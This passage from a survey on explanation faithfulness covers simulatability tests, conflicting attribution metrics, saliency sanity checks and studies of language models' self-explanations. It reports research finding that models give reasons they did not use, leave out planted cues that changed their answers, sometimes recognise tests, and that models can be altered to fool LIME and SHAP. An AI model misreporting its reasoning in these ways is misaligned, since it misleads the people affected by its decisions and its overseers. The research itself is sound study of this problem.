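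The planted-cue test also works only when the model follows the cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "vanishing signal problem" in which fewer models follow a misleading cue as models improve, so researchers have fewer cases to test. A model that never followed the cue could still give false reasons for its other decisions.

### Predicting other decisions

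Mayne and colleagues prefer to test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A person who hears that a bank refused a loan because of late payments should be better able to guess how it would treat a similar applicant who has always paid on time. This property is called simulatability, and they measure it in four steps:

1. A model decides a case and explains its decision.
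2. The researchers choose a similar case.
3. An observer who knows the first decision predicts the second, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model decides the second case, and the researchers check both predictions.

They then calculate

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means the observer predicts every decision correctly, and a gain of 0 means the explanations did not help. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, the gain is −0.20, and the explanations misled the observer.

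Subtracting the accuracy without explanations matters because some decisions are easy to guess. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants, an observer who always predicts a refusal will be right 95% of the time. Dividing by the room for improvement makes easy and hard sets comparable, but it also magnifies chance differences on easy ones. A rise from 0.95 to 0.965 also gives a gain of 0.30, but with 200 cases that is only three more correct predictions.

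The result also depends on which similar cases the researchers choose. If only one detail changes, the test can't show whether the explanation describes how several factors work together. If the case is too different, the observer needs knowledge that no faithful explanation would contain. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This doesn't help an observer predict how the model will answer if asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. They address this by using real records, such as those of patients or employees, that differ in at most two details.

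Tests on real records can also miss an unfaithful explanation when the stated reason is correlated with the real one. The loan model described earlier learned to predict "insufficient salary" from an applicant's postcode. If most people in the postcodes that trigger this reason have low salaries, an observer who believes it will usually predict the model's decisions correctly, and the explanation will have a positive gain even though it names the wrong factor. To expose the mistake, researchers would need enough well-paid applicants from those postcodes, and real data may contain very few.

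An explanation might also help observers only because it contains information that any sensible explanation would. Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations helped observers slightly more, which suggests that they contained some information specific to the model that wrote them.

Most of these observers are language models, which may learn more or less from an explanation than a customer would. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs this kind of test with people as well, and notes that a gain near zero can simply mean the decisions were already easy to predict.

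### When tests disagree

Suppose a platform suspends any account that logs in from a new device or a new country, and a user does both. The suspension notice mentions only the new device. To test sufficiency, the platform keeps the new device and replaces the new country with a familiar one. The rule still suspends the account, so the explanation gets a perfect score. To test comprehensiveness, the platform keeps the new country and replaces the new device with a familiar one. The rule suspends the account even without the stated reason, so the explanation gets the worst possible score.

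In the table, 1 means the account is suspended and 0 means it is active. The table also shows the results if the platform suspends accounts only when both facts hold, as in the earlier fraud example.

| Rule | Facts in the notice | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | Device | 0 | 0 |
| Either fact is enough | Device and country | 0 | 1 |
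| Both facts are necessary | Device | 1 | 1 |
| Both facts are necessary | Device and country | 0 | 1 |

A notice that mentions both facts gets perfect scores under both rules, but it leaves out whether either fact is enough for a suspension or both are necessary. The user needs to know this because avoiding just one of them is enough only if both are necessary. A simulatability test could reveal this gap if the observer had to predict cases with only one of the two facts. An observer who read "Either of these is enough" would predict those cases correctly, while one who read "new device and new country" would have to guess.

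In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the conflict isn't limited to rules like these. They construct a model with four inputs and compare three attributions for the same decision. They measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two inputs with the largest contributions.

| Attribution | Two largest inputs | Infidelity (low is best) | Sufficiency (low is best) | Comprehensiveness (high is best) |
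|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one of the three tests. A company that calculated all three scores could publish only the one that favoured its product, and the figure would still be correct. Training can also favour one test over others. Sun found that training language models to do better on one test of their chains of thought did not reliably improve their results on other tests.

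### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues trace these conflicts to three choices in designing a test: which altered cases to compare with the original (the comparisons), which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one score (the aggregation). They use these choices to describe eight tests for attributions and highlighted inputs. The same choices arise in simulatability, which they do not analyse.

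| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The case without the stated reasons | A large drop in the score is good | One comparison, or a mean over several lengths |
| Sufficiency | The case with only the stated reasons | A small drop in the score is good | One comparison, or a mean over several lengths |
| Infidelity | Many altered versions of the case | A close match between predicted and actual changes is good | Mean |
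| Simulatability | Similar cases | A correct prediction by the observer is good | Accuracy with explanations, relative to accuracy without |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because an explanation often leaves unclear what it is claiming. "Reason: revolving credit" on a refusal notice could mean that the lender would have approved the loan without this problem, or that this problem alone was enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so better measurement wouldn't necessarily bring their results closer together. Whoever chooses a test first has to decide which claim the notice should make.

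Sudjianto and Burakov examine the choice of reference case in US credit refusals, using Nair and colleagues' procedure for turning Shapley contributions into reasons. They find good grounds for choosing a reference case close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the official commentary on Regulation B allows a comparison with applicants who barely passed. The notice is also meant to teach applicants where they fell short, which a comparison with someone who has nearly perfect credit does poorly. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference case near the threshold, but their worked example used a much stronger one. These grounds limit the choice but don't settle it, because in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation the leading reason could still depend on which barely approved applicants the lender picked.

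The case study leaves open how to treat factors that matter only in combination. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default when both are present, and nothing otherwise. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley attribution assigns 2 points each to the credit history and the use of credit, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But correcting either unlisted factor would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed one. If the use of credit looked heavy only because the credit bureau had recorded the wrong balance, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

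The lender could instead rank each factor by how much the score would improve if only that factor changed. This works here but fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor appears to matter, and the notice might omit both. The law requires the principal reasons but does not define how to divide a joint effect, so it doesn't settle which ranking to use. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose between the rankings either, and leave the assessment and aggregation for later work. They recommend that anyone who reports a faithfulness score also state the three choices behind it and the reasons for them. An auditor could also calculate both rankings and look closely at the applicants whose reasons differ between them.

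### Do the tests suit language models?

Language models often give different answers to the same input, whereas credit models usually give the same application the same score. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for language models. It focuses on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests.

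One assumption behind tests of faithfulness is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Herrewijnen and colleagues reply that even a single language model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But an extra space or a missing comma can change a language model's answer, so two inputs that look the same to a person may not be similar for the model. The last assumption is that each part of the input contributes separately, so a researcher can measure a part's effect by deleting it. But a language model may fill the gap from its general knowledge and still label a review as positive after every positive word has been deleted. It may also refuse to answer because the damaged text looks strange.

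Some of these problems have practical remedies. Researchers can run the model many times to separate random variation from the effect of an edit. They can also make harmless changes, such as removing a comma, and check that these affect the decision less than editing the stated reason does. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that a deletion test can still be informative. If an explanation attributes a decision to certain words but deleting them doesn't change the decision, that is evidence against the explanation, though not proof, as the two-fact example shows.

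Tests based on prediction avoid more of the difficulties. Mayne and colleagues use complete, realistic records, which avoids the problem of damaged text. Their method also doesn't require factors to contribute separately, because a written explanation can describe a combination. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't examine simulatability directly because, as they say in a footnote, it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

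They also measured the effect of randomness. For two models, they calculated the gain of an ideal observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. The first model's explanations produced a gain of 0.36, compared with 0.78 for the ideal observer. For the second model, the figures were 0.35 and 0.91. Randomness therefore accounted for about a third of the first model's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of the second's.

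The gain also falls when a system is sensitive to wording, and arguably it should. If a missing comma can turn an approval into a refusal, "your income is too low" is at best part of the reason, and an observer who relies on it should sometimes be wrong.

The reply is incomplete, because researchers who test simulatability still have to infer a model's reasons from its decisions. Two models could agree on every test case for different reasons, with one relying on salary and the other on postcode. Mayne and colleagues also tested mainly yes-or-no decisions about short records, in settings where the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons. They describe extending the method to free text as an open problem, and they occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised the test.

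The gain is also an average, so it can be high even when some explanations lead every observer to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues count those explanations separately. An applicant who receives a refusal can't tell from a gain of 0.30 whether her own letter is one of them. To check, someone with access to the model would have to run altered versions of her application.

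## How faithful are computed explanations?

A computed explanation can go wrong in three ways that people often confuse. Suppose the payment platform described earlier suspends an account and names the new country as the main reason. First, the method may have misdescribed the model, which reacted to something else. Second, the description may be correct but answer the wrong question. The country did add more points than the device, compared with a login at home, but the user wants to know whether using their old phone would have avoided the suspension. Third, the explanation may be correct and relevant, but the model wrongly treats an ordinary holiday as fraud.

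A better explanation method helps only if the old one described the model incorrectly. It would help the user with the old phone, but the holidaymaker needs the platform to change its decision.

### Explanations that barely depend on the model

Early evidence that computed explanations can misdescribe a model came from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained neural networks with random numbers, one layer after another. Once every layer had been replaced, a network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that described its reasoning should have changed completely.

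Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. Plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test. Integrated Gradients, which adds up these responses along a path from a reference image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative contributions quickly became scrambled, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map, so a viewer might not have noticed anything wrong. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without access to the model, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

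*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) complicated the result. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and on these Guided Backpropagation passed. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the images. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model and found that randomising the weights changed the maps a great deal. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong things.

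LIME and Shapley attribution are less likely to fail this badly because they are calculated from the model's own scores, which change if someone scrambles the model. But *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) notes that developers can modify a model so that these methods give misleading explanations while its biased decision rules stay in place.

Readers can't be relied on to notice a wrong explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people on an invented classifier whose rule the researchers knew, so they could set exactly how correct each explanation was. Correctness affected how well people predicted the classifier's decisions, but not at every level of correctness. Some participants predicted the decisions accurately and still described the wrong rule.

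### Computed explanations and self-explanations compared

A company that uses a language model to make decisions can ask it for its reasons or compute them by running it on altered inputs. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two shop listings are for the same Nikon camera. The researchers tested three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B) on ten datasets, including products, restaurants and invented books.

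Each model answered yes or no, scored the importance of every part of the records, and proposed a change that would reverse its answer. For example, a model that had decided a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 were different cameras might propose changing "D850" to "D750". The researchers tried three kinds of prompt, one with ten worked examples. They also computed explanations of the same decisions with three existing methods, CERTA, LEMON and MINUN.

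Teofili and colleagues tested the importance scores by deleting the highest-ranked parts of the records, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measuring how quickly the model's performance fell. They summarised each test as the area under the resulting curve, where a lower area means the deleted parts mattered more. When the explanations scored whole fields, such as a product's name or price, the area stayed below 0.1 for computed explanations and ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 for self-explanations.

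The researchers tested the proposed changes by making each one and asking the model again. The share that reversed the model's answer, called validity, was 0.63 to 0.81 for self-explanations that changed whole fields and 0.82 to 1 for computed ones. Even in the best case, about one in five of the changes the models proposed did not reverse the answer.

Part of the computed methods' advantage is built in. CERTA finds another record that gets the opposite answer and copies its fields into the original, a few at a time, until the model's answer changes. Copying enough of them turns the original into the other record, so a reversal is practically guaranteed, and CERTA's validity was 1 throughout. LEMON, which adapts LIME to this task, hides or replaces parts of the records and measures the effect, much as the deletion test does. The figures therefore don't show that the computed methods found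 the smallest or most informative change. But the built-in advantage is also a good reason to use them, because they have already tried the changes they report, while a model that only writes down a change hasn't tested it.

The drawback is that every altered record requires another call to the language model. Teofili and colleagues reduced the number of calls with a hybrid method, Ellmer. It collects self-explanations from three prompts, keeps the parts of the records they mention most often, and searches for changes only in those parts. Only a change that passes the check becomes the stated reason. Ellmer's results were nearly as good as those of the full methods, with far fewer calls.

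The researchers also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and quoted its formulas, but in several answers it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described using a rule of thumb inspired by LIME rather than the full procedure. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next.

### When methods disagree

Methods that do depend on the model can still contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, and 21 of them said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, one of which described criminal defendants by seven inputs, such as age and number of earlier crimes. For 10 of the 15 pairs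 of methods, the two rankings of these inputs were closer to opposite than to identical for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on fewer than 10% of the positions in their lists of the most important words.

Methods can disagree and still all be faithful, because they can measure different things. Suppose a lender's model adds 10 points of risk for each late payment and 3 for each recent credit application, and an applicant has one late payment and six applications. The score is more sensitive to late payments (10 points each, against 3), but the applications account for more of it (18 points, against 10). A method that measures sensitivity will correctly rank late payments first, and a method that divides up the score will correctly rank applications first.

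The results on defendants and loan applicants fit this pattern. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, both measure sensitivity, and they consistently agreed with each other. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input are both closer to dividing up the score, and they also consistently agreed with each other. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed. LIME and a Shapley method often disagreed elsewhere, but they gave similar rankings on photographs (a correlation of 0.90) when they scored the same regions.

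When explanations disagreed, data scientists had no reliable way to tell whether the methods were answering different questions or one of them was wrong. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for choosing one were that its method had a better theory or was more recent (33%) and that the explanation matched intuition better (32%). People who rely on intuition may choose an explanation that is plausible but not faithful.

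*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded by training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would reduce confusion among data scientists, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### A correct answer to a different question

A feature's contribution to a score may not predict how the score would change if the feature changed, though people often read it that way. If income added 30 points to an applicant's risk, earning more would not necessarily lower the risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference is unsafe for a large class of methods, including Shapley attribution and Integrated Gradients.

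Consider three models that estimate the risk of default from income alone. The applicant earns €30,000 and the reference applicant earns €60,000.

| Model | Risk at €30,000 | Risk at €33,000 | Risk at €60,000 | Income's contribution | Effect of earning €3,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 47% | 20% | 30 points | 3 points lower |
| B | 50% | 55% | 20% | 30 points | 5 points higher |
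| C | 50% | 47% | 40% | 10 points | 3 points lower |

Income has the same contribution in models A and B, because both put the applicant 30 points above the reference case. But a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. The raise would have the same effect under A and C, even though income's contribution differs between them. So you can't tell from the contribution alone what a raise would do. A contribution of zero can be just as misleading, since the risk may be equal at the applicant's income and the reference income but rise or fall sharply in between.

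Under the theorem's conditions, no rule for reading the contributions can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling which way a change will move the score. The theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the difference in score between the case and the reference. If the inputs don't interact, each contribution must also depend only on that input's own part of the formula. The reference must include values outside the range the question is about, such as €60,000 when the question concerns a raise of €3,000. The model must belong to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther off. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but a plain weighted sum does not, and for weighted sums these contributions do give the right direction.

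This result describes the worst case, so it might not apply to the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed one input at a time to see whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's output, then compared the results with the contributions. Shapley attribution and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. Even in a family of very simple formulas with one input, the contribution pointed in the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

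*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extended the negative results to simple functions and showed that attribution can fail even with a single group of correlated inputs. It also proved a positive result for methods that assign one contribution to a whole group, which gives some support to lenders' practice of grouping related inputs before calculating contributions.

Despite the theorem, a credit notice based on Shapley attribution can still be correct when it names "number of late payments" as what separates an applicant from the reference case. The mistake is to turn that contribution into advice, as the language models in Van den Bulck and colleagues' study did when they told people what to do next. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the relevant changes. To find out what a €3,000 raise would do, the lender can change the applicant's income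 from €30,000 to €33,000 and run the model again.

### How much does stating the question help?

Defenders of computed explanations can reply that much of the disagreement arises because nobody has stated the question or the reference case. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that anyone who provides an explanation should also explain how to interpret it, including what readers can and cannot conclude. A lender might write, "Compared with similar applicants who just passed, your use of credit raised your risk the most. This does not tell you how much you would have to repay to be approved."

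The reply addresses much of the problem. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the leading reason often depended on the choice of reference applicants. If lenders stated in each notice which reference applicants they had used, the different reasons would no longer contradict each other, and an auditor could check whether a lender had used the same ones for everyone.

Stating the question an explanation answers doesn't remove every disagreement. LIME's random sampling can still produce two different answers to the same question, and approximate Shapley calculations can contain errors. An honest description of a Guided Backpropagation map might have to warn that the map would look much the same for an untrained model. A lender can also clearly state a question whose answer is of no use to the applicant.

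The law could in principle settle which question matters. In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues rated ten widely used explanation methods against the AI Act. They read Article 86 as requiring explanations of individual decisions to be faithful, stable and short, but not necessarily complete. The table shows some of their scores, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for LIME, SHAP (a popular implementation of Shapley attribution) and DiCE (a program that searches for counterfactuals).

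| Property | SHAP | LIME | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only inputs that influenced the result | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Leaves out only inputs that did not matter | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives similar explanations for similar cases | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Is hard to manipulate | 4 | 1 | 4 |

SHAP got the best overall score for Article 86, 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, a method that looks for a short rule sufficient to produce the decision, came second with 0.68. DiCE got a low score for stability because it can return different changes each time it runs, even though each may be correct.

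These scores are judgements based on published research. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues revised them all and warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. SHAP's full marks for naming only real influences are too generous for some versions of Shapley attribution, since the conditional version can attribute influence to inputs that the model doesn't use. If courts decide that the "main elements of the decision" include what the applicant could have changed, a checked counterfactual would serve the applicant better than the top-rated method.

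### Correct explanations of wrong decisions

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a classifier to detect toxic comments on news sites. It classified 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but 118 of the 314 comments it flagged were not toxic. For some of these mistakes, Shapley attribution gave most of the weight to a single swear word or political term. Integrated Gradients spread the weight over more words.

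Dhara and Sheth present Shapley attribution's focus on single words as a weakness of the method. But if the classifier did react to one word, the attribution correctly revealed a fault in the classifier. A moderator who blamed the explanation might switch to another method and leave that fault in place. Dhara and Sheth studied individual examples and didn't run faithfulness tests, so their results don't show whether the attribution or the classifier was at fault. Deleting the word and running the classifier again would help settle this.

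An explanation method that works only when the model is right would be little use for finding mistakes. In the record-matching study, the computed explanations were about equally faithful for right and wrong answers. Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, but adding worked examples to the prompt removed most of the difference.

A faithful explanation of a wrong decision may not prove that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what happens when someone combines an explanation with common sense. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €29,900, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved them at €30,000. The applicant objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. Even if they should, the lender's mistake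 may be approving people who earn €30,000, in which case it should refuse both.

LIME gives even weaker evidence. If its formula suggests that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, the model's estimates for similar applicants are probably wrong, but the error may be too small to change any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors. In each case, the conflict with common sense shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant, as most models do. Common sense can also be mistaken, for example when a 17-year-old applicant assumes that being a year older would make no difference, although at 18 she could legally sign a loan contract.

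They propose three kinds of evidence that they think should persuade a lender by its own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the lender could have ended up with many other models that are just as accurate overall. Suppose 70% of these would refuse an applicant and 30% would approve her. Whichever decision is right given her data, at least 30% of the models get it wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This is a strong argument for reviewing the decision, but it's less clear that it justifies reversing it, because the refusal could still be correct.

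An applicant has a stronger case when the lender used wrong data. If she can prove that the lender recorded a late payment that never happened, and the model approves her once the record is corrected, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. Counterfactuals are checked the same way, except that here the applicant chooses the values. They argue that EU law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

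The remaining kind of evidence is information the model never had. A student flagged for cheating by a program may have handwritten notes and earlier drafts that show she wrote the essay herself. Even a perfect explanation of the program's decision would not include them, because the program did not use them.

Explanations can still help someone contest a decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that they can be a starting point. A credit file may have hundreds of entries, and an applicant who is told that late payments counted most against her knows which entries to check first, but only if that explanation is faithful.

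## How faithful are language models' explanations of their own decisions?

A lender that uses a language model to judge applications can ask the model to explain its decisions. On average, these self-explanations contain some true information about how the model decides, but they often leave out a factor that changed the decision. Models are also poor at estimating the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Self-explanations have done best on yes-or-no judgements about short records, such as a patient's test results. They gave observers no help with odd behaviour in ordinary conversations.

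### Cues that models don't mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted cues in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples whose correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for it in their chains of thought. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

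Reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer, did better but still left most cues unmentioned. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models six kinds of hint and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

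Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that the wording of a question about a cue can affect a model's explanation more than whether the cue had any effect on its answer. They tested Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, both without a chain of thought. Some prompts asked whether the writer of a Reddit post was in the wrong and included the user's own opinion as a cue. Others were exam questions with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The researchers ran each prompt ten times with the cue and ten times without it to see whether the cue affected the answer. They then asked the model either why it had given its answer or whether the answer would change without the cue.

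| Model and cue | Asked why, named the cue when it had mattered | Asked why, named the cue when it had not | Asked directly, said it mattered when it had | Asked directly, said it mattered when it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 9% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 38% | 3% | 19% | 1% |

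The small model almost never mentioned the cue unprompted, but almost always cited it as an influence when the question mentioned it. If an applicant asks a lender's chatbot "Did my postcode count against me?", the answer could depend more on the model's tendency to answer yes or no than on what happened in her case. The larger model rarely reported being influenced by an exam cue that had made no difference, so its admissions were informative, but it still failed to report most of the cues that had affected its answers.

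### How a model can give a reason it didn't use

A model can give a false explanation without intending to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

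The model's answer was correct and the method it described works, so a reader had no reason to doubt the explanation. The model learned to describe carrying the 1 from the many descriptions in its training text. None of that text described how a neural network should add, so training had to find a method that worked, and nothing forced that method to match the description. A model that refuses a loan could likewise cite a low income because refusal letters often do, regardless of what in the application led to its decision.

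People also explain their choices without mentioning what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, so they rely on general ideas about why people choose things. As evidence, they noted that people who only read about such experiments guessed the same reasons that the participants gave.

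On this account, a model can explain its decision correctly without self-knowledge. Missed payments usually count against borrowers, so a model that cites them will often be right. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to compare the model's explanation with an outsider's guess.

The parallel with people has limits. When a language model explains a decision in the same conversation, it can still draw on internal states it computed while reading the case. So it could have some access to the causes of its decision, even though it has no readable log of them.

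### What would have changed the decision?

Self-explanations are easiest to check when the model names a change that would have reversed its decision, because anyone can make the change and ask again. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for such changes and measured whether they were valid and minimal. A change is valid if it reverses the decision when the model sees the altered case in a new conversation, and minimal if no smaller change would have done so.

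To find the smallest change, they built three simple datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with only two to four facts per case. The datasets covered every combination of values, such as 1,600 possible houses. Each model judged every case, which gave the researchers a complete map of its decisions. They could then calculate how far a valid proposal overshot:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

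Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's proposal, x* is the nearest case with the other outcome, and d is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1 across the dataset.

When the researchers simply asked for a change, OpenAI's o3 gave a valid one every time, but it overshot by an average of 0.16 on incomes, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. For houses it had judged to be worth less than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the biggest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That would have changed its answer, but a reader could learn almost nothing from it about where the model's cutoff was.

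When asked for the smallest possible change, the models erred in the other direction. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The changes that worked were close to minimal, but the models found the exact smallest change in only 15% of all cases, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. An applicant could raise her income by the suggested amount and still be refused again.

The researchers tested two possible causes of the failures and found evidence against both. To check whether the models were inconsistent about where they drew the line, they tried 50 wordings of the income task with Llama 3.3 70B. Of the model's proposals that had failed, 91% failed with all 50 wordings. To check whether the models were unable to compare distances, they had o3 pick the closest of four cases to a given one, and it was right in all 1,000 trials.

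The chains of thought of a version of DeepSeek R1 gave a better clue. In 30 that the researchers read, the model compared the sizes of different changes correctly but never considered whether it would itself decide differently. Explicitly instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training rewards knowledge of the world but not predicting what the model itself would do in a separate conversation. Claude showed the same gap between general knowledge and self-knowledge when it described addition but not its own method of adding.

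*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on a wider range of tasks. In one example, Llama correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a gift box. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. Llama changed "2 pounds" of jelly beans to "3 pounds", which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

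They also tested the revised cases with the earlier conversation still visible. For two of the models, the table gives the share of revisions that produced the intended answer.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, new conversation | Llama 3.3 70B, same conversation | Mistral Small 24B, new conversation | Mistral Small 24B, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday decisions, such as whether to grant a loan | 90% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
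| Predicting incomes | 67% | 99% | 53% | 99% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 0% | 86% |

Researchers asked Mistral to revise mathematics problems so that they would produce a specified answer. Mistral never gave that answer to the revised problems in a new conversation, but it did 86% of the time when the requested answer was visible, probably by copying it. An auditor who tests a counterfactual with a follow-up question in the same chat could therefore get a very misleading success rate. The mathematics results reflect weak arithmetic as well as weak self-knowledge, and newer models would make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

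Larger models do better on some of these tests. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences slightly so that its own judgement of them would reverse. Each doubling in model size went with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that succeeded, though this trend can't continue once the share nears 100%.

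Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The type of case may explain the difference. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" in a review is a tiny edit that changes the meaning a lot, so it can reverse the model's judgement even if the model can't identify its exact threshold. A small edit to an age, income or blood pressure changes the meaning only slightly, so the model has to identify the threshold to reverse its judgement with a small edit. Most credit applications are more like these numerical cases than like film reviews.

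Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to identify the words behind its decision before it edited the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they reversed the decision less often. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had found that a similar instruction cut Llama's success on everyday decisions from 90% to 47%, although it helped in some other cases.

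### Do self-explanations help an observer predict the model?

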